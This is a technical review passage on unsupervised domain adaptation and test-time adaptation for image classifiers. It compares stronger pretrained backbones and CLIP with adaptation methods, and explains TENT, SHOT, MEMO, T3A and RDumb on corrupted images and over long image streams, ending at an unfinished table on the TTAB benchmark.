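Good adaptation methods still add roughly 4 to 12 points to a large pretrained network when the target data differs in visual style, but they usually add little or nothing when it comes from a new place. Switching to a better pretrained network often gains more than adaptation does, and it needs no target data. Most adaptation papers started from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, so a developer with a newer network can infer little from their results about what to expect.

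### A better network with no adaptation

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, compared networks that differed in design, size and pretraining data. They fine-tuned each network on labeled photographs and tested it on the other styles in Office-Home, DomainNet, and a collection of photographs and paintings of 200 bird species. They also used the WILDS camera-trap images. They trained every network with the same kinds of random image alterations.

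The best network tested on Office-Home was ConvNeXt-XL, a large convolutional network pretrained on the 14.1 million labeled photographs in ImageNet-22K. Without adaptation, it scored 83.5 percent, 10.7 points above the best adapted ResNet in the earlier papers surveyed. On DomainNet, a network pretrained partly on images with captions scored 50.3 percent, 5.5 points above the best adapted ResNet, even though the ResNet had labeled images from all the other styles and the newer network had only labeled photographs.

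These comparisons are lopsided, since ConvNeXt-XL has 348 million parameters and the ResNet-50 has 23 million. They show that the choice of network can matter more than the choice of adaptation method, but not that adaptation is useless. The ResNet baseline, which Kim and colleagues copied from earlier work, was also poor. Its source-only scores average 51.7 percent over the three Office-Home targets, while their own source-only ResNet-50 reached 64.1 percent, about the same as the published 63.9 percent for DANN.

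Much of the improvement came from the pretraining data. Swin-B, a transformer network for images, averaged 71.7 percent on Office-Home after pretraining on ImageNet-1K and 80.7 percent after pretraining on ImageNet-22K. A version with more than twice as many parameters added only 2 points.

### Adaptation on top of a strong network

Kim and colleagues then ran five adaptation methods on their two strongest types of network. The table shows four of the methods with ConvNeXt-XL.

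| Target accuracy (%) | Office-Home | Bird paintings | Camera traps | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, source-only | 64.1 | 42.3 | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, source-only | 83.5 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 45.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, DANN | 86.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, CDAN | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 51.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, MDD | 86.4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 42.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XL, MCC | 88.9 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 45.6 |

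CDAN gained about 6 points on Office-Home and DomainNet and almost 12 on bird paintings. On average, it also beat MDD and MCC, two newer methods that had outperformed it in published comparisons with ResNets, so a method's rank on an old network is a poor guide to its rank on a new one.

On camera traps, adaptation added at most 1 point, while using the better network had added almost 11. DANN lowered the score by 15 points with ConvNeXt-XL and by 13 with Swin-L. The unlabeled photos came from 32 cameras that were in neither the labeled set nor the test set, so the methods were not adapting to the cameras they were tested on.

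In Kim and colleagues' tests, every method seems to have beaten the source-only model on Office-Home's clip art, by 3 to 11 points. The paper reports that every method did worse, apparently because one table swaps the source-only scores for clip art and artistic images. That table gives the source-only networks about 74 percent on artistic images and 83 to 85 percent on clip art, but two other tables in the paper have those scores the other way around.

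### The same method on different networks

In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker studied the effect of the backbone under more controlled conditions. They chose five networks of similar size (22 to 30 million parameters), all pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so that differences in their results come from network design rather than size or extra pretraining images. They also put all the adaptation methods into one code base, because the published code gave very different scores even with adaptation switched off.

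The main result of one study is that adaptation helps better networks less. From photographs to clip art on DomainNet, the best method raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 20 percent relative to training on source data alone, but Swin's by only 7 percent. Swin scored 55.5 percent without adaptation, while the best published method with a ResNet-50 scored 54.5 percent.

The table below converts these percentages to points and adds two comparisons that keep the method fixed. The last column divides the gain by the source-only model's error rate. MemSAC was the best method in most of the GeoNet tests. Its rows compare networks that all learned from a million ImageNet images, the first with labels and the others through self-supervised tasks. MoCo is a contrastive method, and MAE trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image.

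| Task and method | Backbone | Source-only (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN | ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 5.6 | 16% |
| | Swin-L | 82.8 | 5.6 | 33% |
| | ConvNeXt-XL | 83.5 | 6.0 | 36% |
| Office-Home, art to products, best method | ResNet-50 | 53.3 | about 9.6 | 21% |
| | Swin, small | 72.6 | about 5.8 | 21% |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art, best method | ResNet-50 | 44.9 | about 9.0 | 16% |
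| | DeiT, small | 50.8 | about 5.1 | 10% |
| | Swin, small | 55.5 | about 3.9 | 9% |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art, MemSAC | ResNet-50, labels | 41.5 | 9.3 | 16% |
| | ResNet-50, SwAV | 36.5 | 8.1 | 13% |
| | ViT-S, MoCo | 30.5 | 3.9 | 6% |
| | ViT-B, MAE | 38.6 | 6.3 | 10% |

The first group does not show the expected decline, but it compares a CDAN score for ResNet-50 taken from an earlier paper with a source-only score that Kim and colleagues measured themselves. If we instead used the source-only scores that Kim and colleagues copied from earlier work, CDAN would appear to gain 18 points on ResNet-50 and two thirds less on the larger networks. The apparent decline therefore depends heavily on how well the old baseline was trained.

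In the MemSAC rows, the network with the lowest starting score also gained the least. A low score leaves more errors to correct, but poor features make them harder for the adaptation method to correct.

The *UDA-Bench* experiments have weaknesses too. They used each method's original settings, usually chosen for a ResNet, which may put newer networks at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this on one Office-Home transfer, where the best settings for CDAN and MCC were the same for small and large networks. The *UDA-Bench* experiments also stopped training at the point of best test accuracy, which can't be found without target labels.

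### How many unlabeled images do the methods need?

Adding more unlabeled images helped little. *UDA-Bench* trained each method on between 1 and 100 percent of the target images in DomainNet and VisDA. In most cases, accuracy with a quarter of the images was within 1 point of accuracy with the full set. For adaptation from paintings to photographs, accuracy stopped rising at 10 to 15 percent of the images.

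Labeled source images helped far more than unlabeled target images. When models were adapted from photographs to clip art, using all of the source labels instead of half raised target accuracy by about 9 points on average, while doubling the unlabeled target images in the same way raised it by less than half a point. A developer with money for more data would have done better to label more photographs, even though the target images were clip art.

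The researchers suggest that the plateau occurs because the training objectives stop improving with more unlabeled images. In DANN and similar methods, the domain head's accuracy also leveled off at about a quarter of the images. A plateau is compatible with Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, although the researchers see a conflict. More unlabeled data lowers the theorem's bound on target error, but only by shrinking the bound's sampling term.

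A quarter of VisDA's target set is still almost 14,000 photographs, so the plateau doesn't mean that a few dozen images are enough. The experiment also covered only adaptation during fine-tuning, not self-supervised pretraining on target images, which may make better use of a large collection.

### CLIP without any source labels

CLIP changes the comparison because it can classify images without labeled source data. It consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pictures with captions so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a bicycle". If $f$ is the image's feature vector and $\mu_c$ is the vector for the description of class $c$, the predicted probability is

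$$P(y=c) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f,\mu_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f,\mu_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar two vectors are and $\tau$ controls how strongly the model favors the closest description. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification.

Zero-shot CLIP scores 84.4 percent on VisDA's photographs without using any of the labeled renderings. Its ResNet-50 version scores 71.8 percent on Office-Home, slightly more than the 69.8 percent that Musgrave and colleagues got from their best adaptation method with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

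Adapted versions do better still. UniMoS++, the method in *Unified modality separation*, leaves CLIP's networks unchanged and trains small layers that split each image's features into two parts. It compares one part with the class descriptions and gives the other to an ordinary classifier, then combines the two predictions. The idea is that some objects, such as chairs, are easy to recognize by sight, while the text side is better at others, such as file cabinets. The small layers learn from source labels, CLIP's zero-shot predictions on the target images, and clusters of similar target images.

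| Target accuracy (%) | CLIP's image network | Zero-shot | UniMoS++ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | ResNet-50 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home | ViT-B | 82.4 | 86.8 | 4.4 |
| VisDA | ResNet-101 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 3.7 |
| DomainNet, five styles as source | ResNet-101 | 50.5 | 58.6 | 8.1 |

The table doesn't isolate the value of unlabeled target images, because UniMoS++ also uses source labels and zero-shot CLIP does not. It would also need to include CLIP tuned on the source labels alone. The method in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) learns better class descriptions for CLIP from labeled source images, without using any target images, and beats zero-shot CLIP by an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks, including Office-Home. A large part of the gains in the table could therefore come from the source labels.

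Zero-shot CLIP is a fair baseline for methods that use no labels. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) adapts CLIP with unlabeled images only. Accuracy on textures rose from 44.4 to 57.7 percent, a large gain for a model already trained on hundreds of millions of images. Accuracy on aircraft types rose only from 18.9 to 22.9 percent, probably because so few of CLIP's initial predictions were right.

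A few target labels are also valuable here. Labeling 5 percent of the target images, chosen from those on which the two predictions disagreed, raised the average accuracy of UniMoS++ with ResNet-50 on Office-Home from 78.0 to 82.4 percent. This 4.4-point gain is more than half as large as the earlier gain over zero-shot CLIP from adaptation with source labels and all the unlabeled images.

CLIP's zero-shot ability disappears on specialized images. It scores 50.1 percent on the WILDS tumor slides, the same as guessing. On camera traps its macro F1 is 9.7, compared with 31.0 for standard training of a small network, and on land use it gets 14.5 percent in the worst region, compared with 32.3. For these tasks, developers still need source labels, and the useful question is what adaptation adds to a fine-tuned CLIP. On camera traps, Proposal2Adapter's 4-point gain over standard training of the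 same network, described in the section on WILDS, is a better guide than any comparison with zero-shot scores. (The section on natural shifts covers methods that adapt CLIP during use.)

### Why does the gain shrink?

The simplest explanation is that a better network leaves fewer errors to fix. This fits the art-to-products result in *UDA-Bench* well, where the gain fell from about 9.6 to 5.8 points but adaptation removed 21 percent of the errors on both networks. The explanation doesn't fit the DomainNet result, where the share of errors removed fell from 16 to 9 percent. There, Swin seems to have already fixed many of the errors that adaptation is good at fixing, such as those caused by a change in color or texture.

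Pretraining may also have already covered the target domain. ImageNet-22K and CLIP's training data contain many more kinds of objects and styles than ImageNet-1K, but CLIP fails on tumor slides, which are rare on the open internet. Kim and colleagues plotted the features of photographs and clip art before fine-tuning. The two styles were clearly separated in a ResNet-50 but largely mixed in ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L, so a method that matches features across domains would have less difference to remove. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only supporting evidence.

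An experiment in *UDA-Bench* tests the effect of coverage more directly. The researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on a million labeled wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, after removing the bird species used in the test. On the shift from bird photographs to drawings, the source-only model scored 58.8 percent, compared with 50.2 after pretraining on the same number of ImageNet photographs. MemSAC added 12.7 points to the ImageNet network but only 8.6 to the iNaturalist one. The gains from better pretraining and adaptation therefore partly overlapped, though using both gave the best result, 67.3 percent. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues report that their 2026 method performs particularly well when the network starts from random weights.

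Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the gain from adaptation also shrank among the five *UDA-Bench* networks that were all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. A more worrying possibility is that large models have already seen the test images. DomainNet's images came from web searches and CLIP's training images also came from the web, so some overlap is likely. Overlap would raise CLIP's zero-shot score and leave less room for adaptation to improve it. We can't tell from accuracy scores how much of CLIP's lead comes from overlap, but overlap can't explain why Swin benefits less from adaptation than ResNet-50, since both were pretrained on the same images.

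Adaptation might also damage good features. DANN's drop in accuracy on camera traps looks like an example, since the same networks did well there with standard training. MCC lowered Swin-L's accuracy on bird paintings from 73.0 to 66.7 percent, but raised ConvNeXt-XL's by 7 points. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that the features got worse, however. Johansson and colleagues found with DANN that refitting the last part of the network with target labels can recover most of the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not run that test. Changing CLIP's own parameters doesn't necessarily do harm either. PADCLIP, which fine-tunes them with a learning rate adjusted to prevent forgetting, scores 86.7 percent on Office-Home with ViT-B and 88.5 on VisDA, almost the same as UniMoS++.

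### Large networks in a new country

Better networks have not closed the accuracy gap between regions. In the *UDA-Bench* tests on GeoNet's scene task, where models learn from American photos, replacing ResNet-50 with Swin raised accuracy on Asian photos from 36.1 to 42.5 percent. But accuracy on American photos rose almost as much, so the gap stayed at about 21 points. On DomainNet, the same change narrowed the gap between photographs and clip art from 37 to 30 points.

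Kalluri and colleagues tested much larger models on GeoNet, up to ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each network on American photos and, for comparison, another on labeled Asian photos, then tested both on Asian photos. The pretraining methods included CLIP and SWAG, and SWAG's used 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. SWAG did clearly better than self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet, but even the largest CLIP and SWAG networks fine-tuned on American photos scored well below those fine-tuned on Asian photos. There was a similar gap when networks trained on Asian photos were tested on American ones, and on GeoNet's object task.

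Adding adaptation does not seem to help. *UDA-Bench* found that with DeiT, a newer network than ResNet-50, more unlabeled Asian photos rarely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The paper also tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on a million labeled photos from Places-205, a large collection of scenes, after removing every photo that appears in GeoNet. This pretraining raised source-only accuracy on the Asian photos from 34.6 to 42.0 percent, but all four adaptation methods tested on the pretrained network lowered it, to between 34.9 and 40.2 percent. Places-205 has the same 205 scene classes as GeoNet, and its remaining photos probably include some from Asia, so part of the gain from pretraining may come from true labels for the target region.

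## How does test-time adaptation repair corrupted images?

Test-time adaptation changes how the network processes corrupted images, not the images themselves. It mainly recomputes the averages that the network uses to normalize its features, then makes small further updates so that the predictions become more confident. On ImageNet-C, the standard test, these two steps lower a ResNet-50's error rate from about 61 percent to 44 percent. But over very long streams of images, most methods that keep updating eventually perform worse than the unadapted model.

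ImageNet-C consists of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images. Many papers report the *mean corruption error* (mCE), which is calculated by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's and averaging the results. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

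### Re-estimating batch statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers. Such a layer receives a set of *channels*, each of which measures one feature at every position in the image, and it rescales each reading $z$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. In ordinary use, the network replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with fixed averages saved from training.

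Suppose a channel's value is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the network classifies anything above 0 as a cat. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the saved mean is 0 and the saved standard deviation is 1. A brightness change then adds 3 to every value, so cats are at 4 and dogs at 2, and the network classifies them all as cats. Recomputing the mean from a new batch with equal numbers of cats and dogs gives 3, and subtracting it returns cats to +1 and dogs to −1. If the corruption had doubled every value instead, dividing by the new standard deviation of 2 would have restored the original values.

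This works only because the batch contains both animals. An undamaged batch of cats alone has a mean of +1, so after the subtraction every cat reads 0. Every dog in a batch of dogs alone reads 0 too, and the class signal is gone. (The section on natural shifts covers what happens when classes are skewed.)

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this step on ImageNet-C. When they recomputed the statistics from all the images with the same corruption and strength, and changed nothing else in the network, a ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. All the families of networks they tested improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE, and so did networks that other researchers had already trained to resist corruptions.

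Small batches give unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues blend the new estimates with the saved ones. For a batch of $n$ images,

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{saved}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and they combine the variances in the same way. The setting $N$ treats the saved statistics as if they came from $N$ extra images. With $N = 16$, even a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4. This is possible because a channel takes readings at many positions in one image. Without the saved statistics, it took about 8 images to beat the unadapted network, and the gains leveled off after 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reached a similar accuracy of 48.7 percent with only a few images, for instance 32.

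Corruption also harms networks that don't use batch normalization. Networks with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, had an mCE of 72.4. This was slightly better than batch normalization without updated statistics, but 10 points worse than batch normalization with them. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption shifts the features of these other networks too, but in a way that is harder to correct.

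### TENT, SHOT, test-time training, MEMO and T3A

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a training step to the re-estimated statistics. Their method, TENT, lowers the *entropy* of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A prediction of 80 percent cat and 20 percent dog has an entropy of 0.50, and one of 97 and 3 percent has 0.13. For each batch, TENT recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes its predictions, and then changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every normalization layer to lower the average entropy. The new scales and shifts affect the next batch. They make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues let TENT update all the parameters, it never beat the unadapted model.

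TENT relies on the model's confident predictions being mostly right, since it has no other guidance. When a model trained on plain handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, its error rate was 71.3 percent, and TENT raised it to 79.8 percent. TENT also needs a batch of images, because with only one, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely.

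SHOT, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, goes over a whole unlabeled target dataset many times. It keeps the final classifier fixed and retrains the part of the network that computes features, using the loss

$$L_{\text{SHOT}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(x))\big]}_{\text{confident on each image}} - \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(x)]\big)}_{\text{varied overall}} + \lambda L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

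The second term prevents the model from labeling every image a cat. If it did so with full confidence, both entropies would be 0. If it confidently labeled half the images cats and half dogs, the average prediction would have an entropy of 0.69 and the loss would be lower. SHOT therefore assumes that the target contains a fairly even mix of classes.

The third term uses pseudo-labels based on the target's own clusters. For each class, SHOT computes a center by averaging the features of the target images, weighted by their predicted probability of belonging to that class. It labels each image by its nearest center, then recomputes the centers and labels once. If the model gives an image a 40 percent probability for the first class and 30 percent for the second, but the image's features lie closest to the second class's center, the pseudo-label moves the prediction toward the second class.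 Lowering entropy alone would move it toward the first.

*Test-time training* requires preparation before the model is in use. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network both to classify images and to tell whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the network's early layers. The program rotates each new image itself, so the correct answer to the rotation task is known. It trains the network on that task for ten steps, classifies the image, and discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

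Test-time training helps if learning to recognize an image's rotation also improves classification. Sun and colleagues proved for a simple class of models that a small step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss whenever the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, the agreement between the gradients correlated with the improvement in test error at 0.93. Measuring that agreement requires true labels, so a user can't check it in advance. The rotation task also suits some images poorly. Test-time training did not improve accuracy on video frames of airplanes, where black margins revealed the rotation and a plane in an empty sky often had no obvious right way up.

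MEMO works on one image at a time and needs no special training. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, make several randomly altered copies $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_B$ of the image, average the predictions for them, and lower the entropy of the average:

$$L_{\text{MEMO}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p(y \mid \tilde x_i)\right)$$

If the model is 99 percent sure that one copy shows a cat and 99 percent sure that another shows a dog, each prediction has low entropy. But their average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes. The model can lower the loss only by being both confident and consistent across copies. MEMO takes one training step on all the parameters, classifies the original image, and then restores the original parameters before the next image. It assumes that the alterations don't change the class and that the user can wait. With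 64 copies, processing an image took about 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for re-estimating the statistics from that image.

T3A, introduced by Iwasawa and Matsuo in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, adjusts only the final classifier and leaves the features unchanged. It represents each class by a prototype, the average of the features in that class's support set. The original classifier labels each incoming image, T3A adds the image's features to the support set for that class, and the nearest prototype determines the final prediction. The method needs little computation because it doesn't compute gradients.

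T3A relies on the features still placing most images nearest to the right class. In the cat and dog example, the cat prototype starts at +1 and the dog prototype at −1. If the damage adds 0.8, cats land at 1.8 and dogs at −0.2. Both are still nearest to the right prototype, so the prototypes move toward the new positions. If the damage adds 3, dogs land at 2, and every dog is nearest to the cat prototype. The dog prototype then never receives an image, and the error remains.

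### Results on corrupted images

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption strength, Wang and colleagues lowered the error rate from 40.8 percent to 17.3 by re-estimating statistics and to 14.3 with TENT. DANN, which also used the source data, reached 18.3. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9 percent with re-estimated statistics and 44.0 with TENT, compared with 50.2 for the best single method of training a network to resist corruptions. A ResNet-50 has an error rate of about 24 percent on clean photographs, so TENT recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to corruption.

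The online version of test-time training also beat a related domain adaptation method that had more data, since that method trained on the source images and the entire unlabeled test set. Averaged over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the error was 20.4 percent for online test-time training and 22.6 percent for domain adaptation. Sun and colleagues think this is because domain adaptation has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, while their method only needs features that suit the corrupted ones.

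Rusak and colleagues later got more out of simple self-training. They chose the settings on four kinds of corruption that are not in the test, and replaced the usual loss on pseudo-labels with one that tolerates mistakes:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the pseudo-label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss never exceeds $1/q$, whereas the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so one badly wrong pseudo-label can have a large effect. With the bounded loss, the method worked best when it used every image, with no confidence threshold.

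| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| MEMO, one image at a time | 69.9 |
| Re-estimated statistics, 8 images at a time | 65.0 |
| Re-estimated statistics, all images | 62.2 |
| TENT | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimization, tuned by Rusak and colleagues | 51.6 |
| EATA | 51.2 |
| Error-tolerant pseudo-labels | 50.5 |

EATA is a version of TENT that skips uncertain predictions and predictions similar to earlier ones, and penalizes large changes to the original parameters. With tuning, plain entropy minimization performed almost as well as EATA, so much of the apparent progress between 2020 and 2022 may have come from better settings. The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer designed to resist corruptions, Zhang and colleagues found that MEMO lowered the mCE from 49.4 to 40.6, while online TENT lowered it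 only to 46.8.

Some methods also help larger networks. For a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, re-estimating the statistics barely changed the mCE (51.7 to 51.6), and for a larger version it raised the mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues infer that this broad pretraining already removes the simple shift in feature statistics. But the error-tolerant pseudo-labels lowered the first network's mCE from 51.7 to 40.9. They also lowered the mCE of the best network on ImageNet-C at the time, a very large one trained with Noisy Student, from 28.3 to 22.0.

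Vision transformers usually have no batch statistics to re-estimate, because their layer normalization uses statistics from within each image, but they can adapt in other ways. Rusak and colleagues continued the self-supervised training of one transformer on corrupted images. Changing only small parts of the network lowered its mCE from 62.3 to 51.8, and changing all of it lowered the mCE to 43.5. The advice to leave most parameters unchanged therefore depends on the network and the training loss.

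By 2025, methods for transformers did well on one corruption at a time, and researchers had turned to mixtures. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MoETTA* that a strong recent method reached 71.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C when corruptions came separately, but 65.9 percent when they were mixed. They ran TENT on each corruption alone and compared the directions in which the parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, and for one corruption the similarity with some others was close to 0. A single update for a mixed batch is therefore a compromise between different directions. MoETTA gives each normalization layer several sets of scales and shifts and learns which set to use for each image.

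### Why corruptions suit these methods

Every image in an ImageNet-C test set has the same kind of corruption. Noise or fog changes the network's average activations by a similar amount in each image, so recomputing the normalization statistics can remove the change. The corruption is close to pure covariate shift because the underlying photographs stay the same, with the same objects, classes and class frequencies.

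A control experiment by Schneider and colleagues supports this explanation. They shuffled all the corruptions and strengths together, so each batch contained many kinds of damage. Re-estimating the statistics then lowered the error rate only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent, compared with a drop of more than 11 points when each corruption came separately.

In the cat and dog example, suppose the brightness change affects only half of a batch, and each half has as many cats as dogs. The readings are 4 for bright cats, 2 for bright dogs, +1 for normal cats and −1 for normal dogs, so their mean is 1.5. Subtracting that mean leaves bright dogs at +0.5 and normal cats at −0.5, so the network gets both groups wrong. With the saved statistics, it would have gotten only the bright dogs wrong.

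If corruption had destroyed the features that the network relies on, correcting the mean and variance could not have brought them back. Because the correction works, Schneider and colleagues conclude that the useful features are mostly still present in corrupted images. They also argue that the test is less artificial than it looks, because dirt on a factory camera, a hospital's scanner or a long hailstorm affects one image after another in much the same way. That argument is fair for these cases, as long as the mix of objects in front of the camera doesn't change at the same time.

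### Collapse over long streams

Most of the results above come from adapting to one corruption and then starting again from the original model. A deployed model would have to keep adapting without restarting. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested this with streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image has two kinds of damage. One gradually fades as the other gets stronger, then a third replaces the first, and so on. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million damaged images, then chose a sequence of damage combinations that kept that accuracy level.

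| Average accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | 750,000 images | 7.5 million, easy | 7.5 million, medium | 7.5 million, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
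| The same without the penalty, with resets | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues call a model collapsed when it does worse than the unadapted one. TENT collapsed even in the shorter test. CoTTA, which learns from a slowly changing teacher and restores a random 0.1 percent of its parameters at every step, collapsed only in the longer test. EATA without its penalty on parameter changes also collapsed in the longer test. Re-estimating the statistics does not cause collapse, because it starts afresh with each batch and so errors cannot build up.

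Entropy minimization is prone to collapse because the loss does not depend on whether the predictions are right. A model that labels every image a cat with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. Zhang and colleagues saw this collapse in early tests where MEMO's changes to the model carried over from one image to the next. The streams draw photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set, so collapse does not require a skewed mix of classes.

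Press and colleagues analyzed a simplified two-layer model whose accuracy can either settle at a high level or rise at first and then collapse, depending on the noise in the data. In both this model and a real network, the parameters kept growing during adaptation. The growth became rapid only after accuracy had fallen, so it can't serve as a warning.

Their remedy, RDumb, is in the last row of the table. It uses EATA's rule for choosing images, drops the penalty, and restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It had the highest average accuracy of all the methods on every test with a ResNet-50. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because adaptation is fast. On each new corruption, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. In a separate test, the reset interval made little difference between 500 and 2,000 batches,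 with accuracy between 46.0 and 46.7 percent, but resetting every 125 batches lowered accuracy to 42.1 percent.

With a vision transformer on the medium stream, EATA also collapsed, scoring 38.5 percent compared with 42.0 for the unadapted model, while RDumb scored 50.2. But resets do not always help. On the hard stream, a Swin transformer scored 9.3 percent without adaptation and 8.0 with RDumb. Evidently, collapse can begin between resets, or adaptation can be harmful from the start.

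Later methods are designed to avoid collapse without discarding everything the model has learned. *BP-TTA* (2026) keeps a prototype for each class, as T3A does, but updates it only from confident predictions, because pseudo-labels tend to get noisier as the shift continues. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every stream. It reports that its own method performs about as well as RDumb and has no interval to tune. It also found the long-run problem on artistic images and DomainNet, including in several newer methods whose slowly changing teachers should in theory have prevented it.

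## Does test-time adaptation help on natural shifts?

Test-time adaptation helps on some natural shifts, but less reliably than on corrupted images. Methods that improve accuracy on noisy and blurry images often lower it on newly collected photographs, and some fail almost completely when one class dominates the incoming images. The most consistent gains on new photographs come from methods that combine predictions for several altered copies of each image.

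### Early warnings about batch statistics

ImageNet-V2 is a test set that researchers built by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that re-estimating the batch statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on this set from 62.0 to 58.3 percent. The new photographs have much the same colors and textures as the old ones, so the statistics saved from training still describe them well, and estimates from one batch are less precise. Re-estimation did reduce the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, from 8.5 to 6.5 points.

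Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, found the same contrast. Re-estimating the averages raised accuracy from 38.1 to 46.9 percent on ImageNet-C but lowered it from 63.2 to 60.9 percent on ImageNet-V2. They traced the loss partly to data augmentation. The saved averages come from randomly altered training images, while the new ones come from unaltered test images, so they differ even without a shift. When they applied the training alterations while re-estimating the averages, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 reached 63.8 percent, only 0.6 points higher than without adaptation.

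Re-estimation exactly reverses a shift that turns every reading $z$ in a channel into $az + b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ at every position in every image. Fog changes the readings in roughly this way, but a different style of furniture does not.

Re-estimation can lower accuracy when images gain a black border. In the cat and dog example from the previous section, the channel is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose a border covers three quarters of every image and has a channel value of −2, while the middle of the image stays the same. The channel's mean falls to −1.5 and its standard deviation is still 1. Subtracting the new mean moves cats to 2.5 and dogs to 0.5, so the network classifies every dog as a cat. Burns and Steinhardt added such a border to real images, and re-estimation lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 52.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6 to 11.8 percent on a reduced version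 of ImageNet.

### The TTAB benchmark

Early papers used different networks, settings and datasets, which made their methods hard to compare. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, put 11 methods into one code base, TTAB, and ran them on the same starting networks.

They tuned the methods with true test labels. Each method could take up to 50 training steps on a batch (25 for large images), and they used the labels to choose which step to keep. In the *episodic* version, the network returned to its original parameters after every batch. In the *online* version, it kept its changes, and they also used the labels to search for the best learning rate and number of steps. Users don't have test labels and couldn't tune this way, so the results are optimistic.

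| Error (%), lower is better | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
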